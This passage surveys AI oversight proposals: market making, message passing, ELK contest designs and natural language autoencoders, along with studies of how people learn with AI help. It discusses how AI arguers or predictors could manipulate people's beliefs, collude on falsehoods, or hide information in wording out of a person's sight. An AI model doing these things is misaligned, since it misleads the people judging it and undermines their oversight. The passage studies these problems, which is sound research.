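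This problem is older than market making. In "How to buy a truth from a liar", Katja Grace suggested paying an informant whenever the information changes the buyer's mind. According to *AI safety via market making*, Paul Christiano considered the scheme and eventually concluded that it couldn't work, because a liar who planned ahead would split the information into tiny pieces to collect the most money. If the payment is the distance the buyer's probability moves, splitting earns more when some pieces raise the probability and others lower it. Suppose the buyer starts at 0.5 and the informant has ten facts, five that each raise the probability by 0.08 and five that each lower it by 0.08. The informant earns nothing by revealing all ten at once, because the buyer stays at 0.5, but earns 0.8 by revealing them one at a time and alternating between the two kinds.

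Hubinger's solution is to require a myopic arguer, one that maximises only the reward of its current step. It would present the five favourable facts together, because that moves the prediction furthest, and then present the five unfavourable ones at the next step. The person would have heard all ten facts after two steps.

Hubinger regards this dependence on myopia as an advantage. A debater has to plan ahead within a debate, but it must not behave well in one debate to gain something in a later one. To rule that out, developers would have to determine how far ahead a system plans. In market making, they only need to determine whether it plans ahead at all, which Hubinger expects to be considerably easier.

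The proposed overseer is the predictor itself. Developers would ask it to predict whether the person, after hearing all the arguments, would conclude that the arguer or the predictor was looking ahead, and they would add that prediction to each system's loss. The check can therefore be no better than people's judgement about the inner workings of AI systems, and it is that good only if the predictor already forecasts their judgement honestly.

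Shah and Hubinger also disagreed about what a myopic arguer would do. In Shah's example, a person has to estimate how many of a large number of flipped coins came up heads. Both AI systems can see all the coins, but the person sees only those the arguer reveals, one at a time, and assumes that half of the rest are heads. Say there are 1,000 coins, 600 of them heads, and the arguer can reveal ten. If it picks them at random, the person's final estimate will be 501 on average (about six heads among the ten revealed, plus half of the other 990). A good predictor therefore starts by predicting 501, although it can see that 600 are heads. Each new coin moves the prediction by about half a coin, so the arguer gets a small reward at every step. It would get no reward if it behaved so predictably that the predictor could foresee the person's final estimate exactly.

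Hubinger replied that drip-feeding coins is highly non-myopic. Shah disagreed, because once the predictor has adapted to the arguer's habits, revealing a random coin earns the arguer more reward at each single step. Hubinger answered that a myopic arguer, as he uses the term, takes the predictor as given and ignores how its own habits have shaped the predictor's expectations. He conceded that ordinary training doesn't guarantee such an arguer and that developers would need some further constraint. Shah guessed that market making would fail to converge on the truth in the coin example even with unlimited data and computing power. A simulation could test this, and Shah considered writing one.

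### Predictions that change the person

The predictor, like the arguer, can gain by influencing people. The arguer sees its predictions during training and may quote them, and after training people will read its answers. Suppose a prediction of p leads a person to a final belief of 0.3 + 0.5p. A prediction of 0.6 is then exactly right, with a loss of 0.673. A prediction of 0.8 moves the person to 0.7, so it is wrong by 0.1, but its loss is lower, at 0.639. The loss is lowest when the prediction is about 0.82.

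The exaggeration helps the predictor because its loss is lower when the person is nearly certain. Even a perfect prediction has a loss of 0.673 if the person ends up at 0.6, compared with only 0.20 if they end up at 0.95. A predictor that can influence the person therefore gains by making them more certain, whether or not the certainty is justified.

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that when a forecast affects the outcome, the forecast with the best expected score is generally not one that comes true. For yes-or-no questions, if the forecaster's influence is limited, designers can choose a scoring rule that brings the best-scoring forecast as close as they like to one that comes true. The paper proves that this is impossible with more than two outcomes, so it would not fix the version of market making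 for open questions.

In Rubi Hudson's later work on joint scoring rules, several predictors compete, and each one's score depends on how much better it predicts than the others. If the person becomes easier to predict, all the predictors' losses fall together, so none gains an advantage over the others.

Yes-or-no market making also allows a simpler fix, because the person states a probability instead of just an answer. Designers could subtract the loss that even a perfect prediction would have incurred. In the example, the honest prediction of 0.6 would then score zero, the best possible score, and the exaggerated one would score worse. This removes the reward for making people certain, but the predictor could still gain by making their final answers vary less.

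Hubinger prefers a predictor that ignores its own influence and forecasts what the person would believe if nobody saw the forecast. A predictor that takes its influence into account can also predict well, so developers would have to check which kind they had trained.

### Predicting people and manipulating them

Even a predictor that never tries to influence anyone has to learn what influences people. The researcher Scott Garrabrant, who had argued for building AI systems that don't model people at all, debated with Shah whether learning this is dangerous in itself.

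Much of their exchange concerned iterated amplification, a method in which a model learns to give the answers that a person would give with help from copies of the model. The model therefore learns to match the person's answers while also helping to shape them. In principle, training could improve the match by changing either the model's answers or the help it gives. If training changed the help so that the person gave answers that were easier to match, it would be teaching the model to manipulate the person.

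The path of the gradient, the calculation that determines how training adjusts the model, is therefore what matters. In iterated amplification, the gradient runs only through the student's answer. Garrabrant could imagine accepting that this leaves no direct incentive to manipulate, but he suspected that a little pressure might still reach the assistant over many rounds. His main worry was that a model trained to predict a person across a wide range of situations learns almost the same skills it would need to manipulate that person.

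Shah asked Garrabrant to imagine a model that learns from an automated procedure, which it obviously has no incentive to manipulate. If a person gave exactly the same feedback, the trained model would be the same, so Shah asked where an incentive to manipulate the person would come from. Garrabrant agreed about that case, but only because someone who mechanically follows a procedure reveals little about how people think. Shah thought that tasks lie on a spectrum, with such procedures at one end and sales and marketing at the other. He expected a system that designs transistors to learn mostly about transistors, even if a person judges its work. He didn't dispute that prediction and manipulation draw on many of the same skills, and he found debate a less clear case than amplification.

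Market making seems to belong near the marketing end. Training adjusts the predictor through pₜ and treats b as fixed, so by Garrabrant's test the predictor has no direct incentive to manipulate anyone, but it has to learn how people respond to arguments on every topic in its training. The arguer is more of a concern because its whole reward comes from shifting a prediction of someone's beliefs. One version of the rules runs the arguer's gradient through the predictor, so training can identify which changes in the argument would shift the predicted belief most. Developers discard the arguer after training but keep the predictor, which has also learned how people respond to arguments. If Shah is right, it would learn less about this from questions about mathematics than from questions about politics.

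### How much one person can take in

Shah also objected that market making can't handle questions as hard as debate can. A debate judge only has to decide which of two arguments is better, so a short debate can settle a question whose full tree of arguments is far too large for the judge to read. In market making, the person has to reach the right answer from the arguments they are shown. In the analogy with complexity theory, debate reaches PSPACE but market making reaches only NP, the same class as a single adviser.

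He illustrated this with a person who must sum a long list of numbers but can add only two at a time. If the list has 1,024 numbers, two debaters need to halve it only ten times, as in the prime-counting game. In market making, the person has no reason to believe the arguer's claim about half the list, so they would need to see all 1,023 additions.

Hubinger answered that the arguer could quote the predictor. For the list 3, 8, 4, 6, the arguer says that the predictor gives 11 for the first two numbers and 10 for the last two, and that 11 + 10 = 21. The person checks only that last sum. If the predictor is right about shorter lists, the arguer can gain reward by exposing any wrong total for a longer one. A predictor that leaves the arguer nothing to exploit must therefore be right about lists of every length. Hubinger later extended the argument to the class R, which contains every yes-or-no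 problem that a computer can settle in finite time, however long. The full result also requires a way for the person to refer to texts that are too long to read.

Shah objected that the person now has to trust the predictor on matters that nobody has checked. Two wrong predictions, such as "8 − 5 = 2" and "2 + 5 = 8", could each be used to support the other. Another commenter thought that arguments from simpler cases would be more convincing, so correct answers for short lists would lead to correct answers for longer ones. Shah replied that outside arithmetic, it is often unclear what the simpler case would be.

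Small errors also accumulate. If each of the 1,023 additions behind a total had a one-in-a-thousand chance of error, all of them would be right only 36% of the time.

The person may also listen to arguments other than the approved kind. For example, the arguer might say that it picked two of 100 numbers at random and got 20 and 30, so the total must be around 2,500, when it actually picked two of the largest and the total is about 1,000. Hubinger expected some later argument to correct this, but Shah pointed out that this works only if the later argument fits within the rounds available.

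Irving also doubts that R is the right result once practical obstacles are considered, such as the limited amount of data people can provide. He says he has no formal model to support this doubt, and he still finds market making interesting.

### Tests without people

Market making has attracted much less work than debate. The AI Alignment Forum's entry on it, *Market making (AI safety technique)*, is a stub that lists three posts. Holmes (2024), in *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making*, built a toy version for a course project. It showed that openly available language models could play both parts, but it left out the training, and Holmes says it falls short of evaluating the proposal.

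In November 2025, Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues ran a larger set of experiments with 16 models in *From Competition to Coordination*. In each run, one model gave a claim, its reasoning and a probability. A second copy of that model then wrote a one-sentence argument, "without making up information", to shift the probability as far as possible. The first copy judged again, and this repeated until its last three probabilities were within 0.2 of each other or it had given ten. The researchers compared the accuracy of the last judgement with that of the first.

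| Average change in accuracy (percentage points) | GPT models | Qwen models | Llama models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | +2.7 | +6.1 | +5.0 |
| Everyday dilemmas (Scruples) | +1.2 | +6.1 | +1.1 |
| General knowledge (CommonsenseQA 2.0) | +1.0 | +6.7 | +0.9 |
| Basic moral judgements (ETHICS) | +1.8 | +6.1 | +0.7 |
| Fairness (ETHICS) | −1.0 | +10.0 | −0.9 |

Individual results varied widely around the averages. Accuracy rose in 58 of the 80 combinations of model and test. Qwen 8B gained between 11 and 18 points on every test, while gpt-oss-20b lost accuracy on four of the five. Medium-sized models tended to gain most, perhaps because larger ones had less room to improve. Gho and colleagues report that market making was up to 8% more accurate than debate.

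These results provide little evidence about Hubinger's proposal, because the first copy gave its own opinion instead of predicting anyone else's. Neither copy was trained on the outcome, and the second was told not to invent facts, so the experiments can't show whether the arguer learns to swing the predictions or whether the predictor learns to influence people. They do show that models often improve their answers after receiving objections, although some of the gain might come from answering several times. The stopping rule was also loose. It would count successive probabilities of 0.42, 0.55 and 0.48 as settled, even though the model had changed its answer twice.

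No published study appears to have tested market making with a human judge. Such a test would have to show that people's beliefs settle after a long series of arguments, and that they settle on the truth. The debate experiment by Carro and colleagues gives some reason for caution, because people who discussed a debate among themselves became more confident without becoming more accurate.

### Paying for better decisions

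*Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, April 2026) extends market making from yes-or-no forecasts to decisions of any kind. It starts from a problem with paying for information according to how useful it looks on arrival. Suppose a person thinks an event has a 10% chance of happening. An AI knows an alarming fact that would raise the estimate to 40%, and context that would bring it back down to 20%. Under a logarithmic score for forecasts, the alarming fact alone looks like an improvement of 0.31, while the fact and the context together look like an improvement of only 0.04, so the AI earns more by leaving out the context.

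Their marginal value mechanism delays the payment:

1. Copies of the AI take turns to add information.
2. After each message, the person notes what they would now decide.
3. When no copy has anything profitable to add, the person looks back with all the information and judges how much each message improved the decision.
4. Each copy receives the improvement due to its own message, minus the cost of producing that message.

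If the first copy reveals only the alarming fact, a second copy can add the context and earn 0.09. The person can then see that 40% was a worse forecast than 10%. The first copy loses 0.05, but it would have earned 0.04 by revealing both facts at once.

Under this rule, swinging the person back and forth earns nothing extra. Apart from costs, the rewards always add up to how much better the last decision is than the first, in the person's final judgment. If the person goes from 0.5 to 0.9 to 0.3 and back to 0.9, the copies earn a total of 0.37, the same as for a single move from 0.5 to 0.9, and the copy that moved the person to 0.3 loses reward.

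The total still depends on the person's final judgement, so a group of copies could gain by agreeing on a convincing falsehood. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh set no fixed limit on the number of copies, so that the next one could always profit by exposing the others. They prove that, in equilibrium, the first copy sends a message that no later copy can profitably correct, and the rest stay silent. The first copy picks whichever such message looks most valuable to the person.

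That message need not be the most useful one, as their own example shows. A person has to choose between two options, and the better one looks worse at first. One low-cost message would point the person to the better option, but a second low-cost message would misleadingly refute it. The reply that would restore it has a cost of 100, far more than the decision is worth. No copy would send that reply, so the first copy never sends the useful message and the person makes the wrong choice. As with obfuscated arguments in debate, a true claim can lose because the cost of defending it is too high. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh hope to prove that the harm can never exceed the cost of defending the correct information, but have not yet done so.

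## Message passing: a person who carries information from one AI to another

Message passing, which Stuart Armstrong proposes in *Humans as a truth channel*, compares what a person says with the right answer, whereas market making treats the person's own judgement as final. In the simplest form of message passing, one AI, the explainer, has certain facts and talks to a person. The person then talks to another AI, the questioner, which tries to work out what the facts are. Both AIs earn reward when the result is accurate. Since the facts can reach the questioner only through the person, it seems that the person must understand them.

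Armstrong raises the objection that a person can carry a message without understanding it, just as someone can read aloud a sentence in a language they don't speak. The two AIs also share a reward, so neither gains by exposing such a shortcut, whereas an opponent in a debate would. Most of the proposal consists of restrictions meant to prevent such shortcuts.

### Closing the shortcuts

In an open conversation, the questioner does best by extracting whatever it can from the person, including things that mean nothing to them. Armstrong therefore replaces the conversation with a single yes-or-no question, and the person's answer is the result. The questioner makes no guess of its own, so it gains nothing by decoding the person's words.

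Drawing the question at random from a large collection stops the explainer from simply dictating the answer, and asking only one spares the person a long interrogation. In Armstrong's version, the questioner is needed because the questions are technical. It receives a yes-or-no question, for example about what the world will look like if some event happens, and has to put it into words that the person understands. It can't examine the person to do this. Its reward depends on a correct answer, so it gains by being clear.

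The last restriction saves effort. Armstrong suggests running the full procedure only about one time in a thousand and just giving the person the explanation the rest of the time. If the explainer can't tell which runs will be graded, its best option is to always give the message that would score highest in a graded run.

Such rare grading makes learning slow. Suppose people answer correctly 80% of the time after one style of explanation and 70% after another. A good chance of detecting that difference requires roughly 290 graded answers for each style. If one in a thousand is graded, that means about 290,000 explanations in each style. Someone must also know the right answer in every graded run. If the question is how a flood barrier would affect a town, the answer may become available only after the town builds one.

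*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* proposes similar occasional checks for the staff of AI companies. Independent auditors pick a piece of research, and the people responsible for it have to explain it without AI assistance. They must thoroughly understand its design and how the code behaves, but they don't have to explain why a model behaves as it does beyond what the industry generally understands. If they fail, work that depends on the research stops until they can pass. Unlike Armstrong's procedure, which puts pressure on the AI that does the explaining, these audits put pressure on the staff.

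### Twenty questions and a million

Suppose the subject is a flood in a town with 10,000 buildings. Each question is whether the water will reach a given building by a given hour, and half of the answers are yes. If the explainer knows the question will be one of 20, it can give a person the 20 answers. A person who memorises them will score perfectly without learning anything about the flood.

With 100 different hours, there are a million possible questions. The same list now helps only if the question drawn is one of its 20 entries, so someone who uses the list and guesses the rest will be right 50.001% of the time overall. The explainer does far better by saying that the water is 2 metres above sea level and will rise by 10 centimetres an hour. A person with a map of the town's heights can then work out that the water will reach a building at 5 metres after 30 hours, and can answer the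 other questions the same way.

This counts as some understanding of the flood, but the person may have no idea why the water is rising.

| What the person learns | 20 known questions | A million questions about arrival times | Questions about a flood barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 answers | All right | Almost pure guessing | Guessing |
| The rule about the water level | All right | All right | Guessing |
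| The rule and the cause of the flood | All right | All right | Better than guessing |

The explainer has no reason to teach the cause if every question is about arrival times. It could even blame a burst dam for a flood that a storm caused, and would lose nothing unless the right answer to some question depended on the cause. Armstrong left open how to choose questions that guarantee an understanding of what the person cares about.

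Messages that give the person a cruder rule can also earn reward. If nine answers in ten were no, the message "always say no" would earn 90% of the reward. Designers can balance the answers, but "say yes if the building is near the river" might still do well, and they would have to notice that rule and add questions on which it fails. As with the checks of a conference schedule, a person can follow a procedure correctly without understanding the reasoning behind it.

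Both AIs can also influence how the person answers. A questioner that can work out the answer might hint at it in the question, so the person would need no explanation. Using a questioner that lacks the explainer's information would prevent this. The explainer might tell people to ignore their doubts, which raises the score whenever its rule is more reliable than their own judgement. Armstrong assumes that neither AI can manipulate the person outright. Since the reward depends on the truth, milder influence at least pushes people towards right answers on the questions in the collection, but it may leave them unable to answer any others.

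### Reporters that a second model has to use

A related idea appeared in a 2022 contest on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of training an AI system to report honestly what it has learned about things that people can't observe. The system that answers people's questions is called a reporter. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) explains why rewarding a reporter for correct answers may not make it honest.

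Suppose an engineer grades two reporters on 1,000 programs. One reports whether each program works, and the other reports what the engineer would conclude. If the engineer is right about all 1,000, both score 1,000. Their reports differ only later, on programs with flaws too subtle for the engineer to notice. Friedl and colleagues prove that if training does not favor any perfectly performing system over another, it may produce the reporter that simulates the engineer. If the engineer makes predictable mistakes on 30 of the programs, the grades actively favor the simulator, which still scores 1,000 while the honest reporter scores 970.

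Many contest entries tried to break the tie by requiring a second model to use the reporter's answers. According to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, the contest drew 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes, and 16 winning entries were of this type, more than of any other. In the most common version, the second model had to guess the internal state of the system the reporter was describing. In others, it had to predict future observations or carry out a physical task.

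Victoria Krakovna, Vikrant Varma and Ramana Kumar submitted one of these entries. The contest's standard scenario is a diamond in a room watched by a camera, where a thief might put a fake picture in front of the camera. In their design:

1. The reporter receives the first half of a video.
2. A second model, the predictor, can learn about the video only by asking the reporter questions.
3. The predictor uses the answers to forecast the second half.
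4. Training improves both models according to the accuracy of the forecast. It also trains the reporter on questions and answers written by people, to keep its answers in ordinary language.

Suppose that in ten of 100 videos, a thief has taken the diamond and hidden the theft with a fake picture. In the second half of every video, the owner walks in and removes anything that blocks the view. A reporter that simulates people's beliefs always reports that the diamond is there, so the predictor wrongly forecasts the second half of ten videos. With an honest reporter, it can forecast all 100 correctly. The honest reporter has no advantage if the second half never reveals the theft, so the design needs training videos in which what happens next depends on something people would have missed.

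The designers saw two ways around it. The predictor could ask what the camera recorded and work out the rest itself, so the reporter would not have to interpret anything. The answers could also carry information that no person would notice, perhaps through changes in wording that don't affect the meaning, much as CycleGAN hid a photograph's details in a map. The designers suggested penalising answers that are long or unpredictable, and questions and answers that don't sound human. They acknowledged that penalising length could make the system less capable and that penalising unpredictability would not solve the general problem.

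Controlling the wording is not enough, because people can't settle some questions from what they see. A reporter could answer those questions with whatever is useful to the second model, whether or not it is true. Such questions are common in the cases that matter, where tampering is possible and the picture may not show what is happening in the room. The Alignment Research Center was not sure that a model could exploit this freedom efficiently, so it awarded prizes to entries that would fail only if one could.

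Another group of proposals had the system hand part of its work to a model that reasons as people do. This helper was meant to be useful only if the system described the situation to it honestly. The organisers objected that the system might do better by describing an invented situation, chosen because the helper's reasoning about it would happen to produce a calculation the system needed. The helper would then do useful work while being completely wrong about the world, as Armstrong's person might in the simplest version of message passing.

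In all these contest designs, a human-readable format replaces the person. This saves a lot of human labour, since no one has to read the answers while the models practise on huge numbers of examples. But the format can let through information that a person would never take in. In Armstrong's final version, by contrast, the questioner receives only the person's yes or no and never reads the explanation, so hidden content is useless unless it changes that answer.

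Rewarding a reporter for being useful to a person, as some contestants suggested, does not automatically make it honest either. Suppose the person has to predict the rest of a video that keeps showing the fake picture. If the reporter says the diamond is there, the person will correctly predict what the screen will show, but if it says the diamond is gone, the person could predict an empty stand. The organisers concluded that a reporter that simulates human beliefs would be more useful for this task than an honest one. So in message passing, the questions have to be about the room rather than the screen.

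### English text between two copies of a model

In a more recent system, one copy of a language model has to inform another in plain English. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how the first copy turns the model's activations, the long lists of numbers that represent its internal state, into a short description. The second copy tries to rebuild the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards the first copy for how close the rebuilt numbers are to the originals.

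This reward doesn't require readable text, and in some early runs the text became garbled while the reconstructions improved. To address this, the researchers first trained both copies on ordinary summaries, then penalised the describing copy for departing from that style. The main systems recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations, compared with 30% to 40% after training on the summaries alone.

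Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested for hidden content. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so the exact wording seems to carry little of the information. These tests are weaker evidence about whether the choice of details carries hidden information, because a faithful paraphrase keeps the same details.

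Many of the details were false. One description of a text about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Deleting true claims damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, so the reward favours truth to some extent. But deleting false claims related to the topic did more damage than deleting unrelated false ones, so a false detail can evidently help the other copy, perhaps by pointing it to the right topic.

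Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that this problem is built into the reward. The reward measures only whether a description contains enough information to identify an internal state, and a description can do that while still being wrong about the state. For example, descriptions mentioning that the model suspected a test were more common during tests than in ordinary use. Šekrst and Geld point out that the same would happen if the underlying state merely indicated that a prompt looked artificial. Likewise, the false story about a burst dam could accompany accurate answers about arrival times.

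The descriptions can still be good sources of hypotheses. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, they suggested that it was treating the user as a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to look for faulty training data, and they found examples in which the prompts had been translated into English but the replies had not. They could confirm the suggestion because they had access to the training data.

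### What people can do on their own afterwards

Message passing rewards what a person can do after the explainer has gone, and researchers can measure that without building the whole protocol. The closest experiment so far is *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023). The researchers searched the internal representations of AlphaZero, a chess program far stronger than any person, for ideas that didn't appear in human games. They kept only the ideas that another AI could learn and use, and tried to teach some of them to four grandmasters.

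Each grandmaster first solved four puzzles on each of three or four ideas. They then studied AlphaZero's preferred moves in the same positions, with no explanation in words, and finally solved new puzzles on the same ideas.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct on new puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

These percentages correspond to about 13 correct answers out of 52 before the lesson and 24 out of 52 after it. There was no comparison group, and the new puzzles may have been easier. An answer also counted as correct only if it agreed with AlphaZero. The grandmasters discussed the purpose of the moves in their comments, which gives some reason to think that they had learned something. On the new puzzles, they also often mentioned AlphaZero's move but then chose another, which Schut and colleagues attribute to overthinking. A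 single yes-or-no answer would not show this partial understanding. Schut and colleagues add that an idea that is easy for another AI to learn may not be easy for people.

Ordinary learners have had mixed results with AI help. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave some participants a GPT-5 assistant that already had the solutions to a set of fraction problems. After 12 problems, the researchers removed the assistant without warning and set three more. People given the assistant solved 57% of these, compared with 74% for people who worked alone throughout. The experiment was flawed because it excluded people who solved too few of the first 12 problems, and the assistant could have helped weak participants avoid exclusion.

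A second experiment, with 585 people in the final analysis, fixed this by testing everyone before the assistant appeared. The gap shrank to 71% versus 77% but remained statistically significant. The results also depended on how people said they had used the assistant.

| Group | Problems solved alone afterwards |
|---|---|
| Never had an assistant | 77% |
| Mainly asked it for answers (61% of those with access) | 65% |
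| Asked for hints or clarification (27%) | 76% |
| Had access but said they didn't use it (12%) | 89% |

The groups had similar scores on the first test, but people chose how to use the assistant, so the table doesn't prove that asking for answers caused the worse results. Even the people who asked for hints did no better than those who never had an assistant.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews several other trials. In a 2025 trial of 117 people, ChatGPT improved essays but made no detectable difference to what the writers learned. Shen and Tamkin found that software engineers who used AI while learning a new programming library scored 17% lower on a later quiz than engineers who learned without it. By contrast, in Contractor and Reyes's supervised experiment with 211 people, access to an assistant raised scores on a later unaided test by 0.27 standard deviations.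 The gains were mostly among people who had asked for explanations of concepts. Those who had used the assistant to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had it.

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), which describes that experiment, reports that the learning session alone raised scores by 1.02 standard deviations, so access to AI added about a quarter to that gain. A smaller gain remained a week later. The students with access did better on the test but didn't rate their own knowledge any higher, so asking people how much they have learned is a poor substitute for testing them.

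Help meant to teach can also work well. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports a 2024 experiment with 274 people, in which those who received ChatGPT's help with mathematics improved by 17% and those who received no help improved by 1.85%. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* notes that in earlier research, giving people an explanation without a recommended answer helped them learn without making their decisions less accurate. However, that research had tested this only where the AI's recommendation was correct.

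A person can also learn when to trust an AI without learning much about the subject. *Learning in Human-AI Collaboration* reports an experiment in which 288 people predicted house prices with help from an AI model. People who had used models with visible rules, especially rules based on only a few factors, made better predictions when they later worked alone. People learned more about how much weight to give the AI's advice when the model's rules were hidden or more complicated. That skill would help a judge in consultancy, but not a person in message passing, who has to answer without any advice to weigh.

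These findings suggest that the timing of the test matters a great deal. In the fraction experiments, a reward based on scores while the assistant was present would have favoured handing over answers, whereas one based on the last three problems would have penalised it. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) likewise found that people's performance on logic puzzles while using AI overstated what they could do without it.

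Nobody seems to have trained an explainer on people's unaided answers to randomly chosen questions, so it is unclear which shortcuts it would learn. It could also raise its score by keeping people willing to try, without improving their understanding. In the first fraction experiment, people who had lost their assistant skipped 20% of the final problems, compared with 11% for the others.
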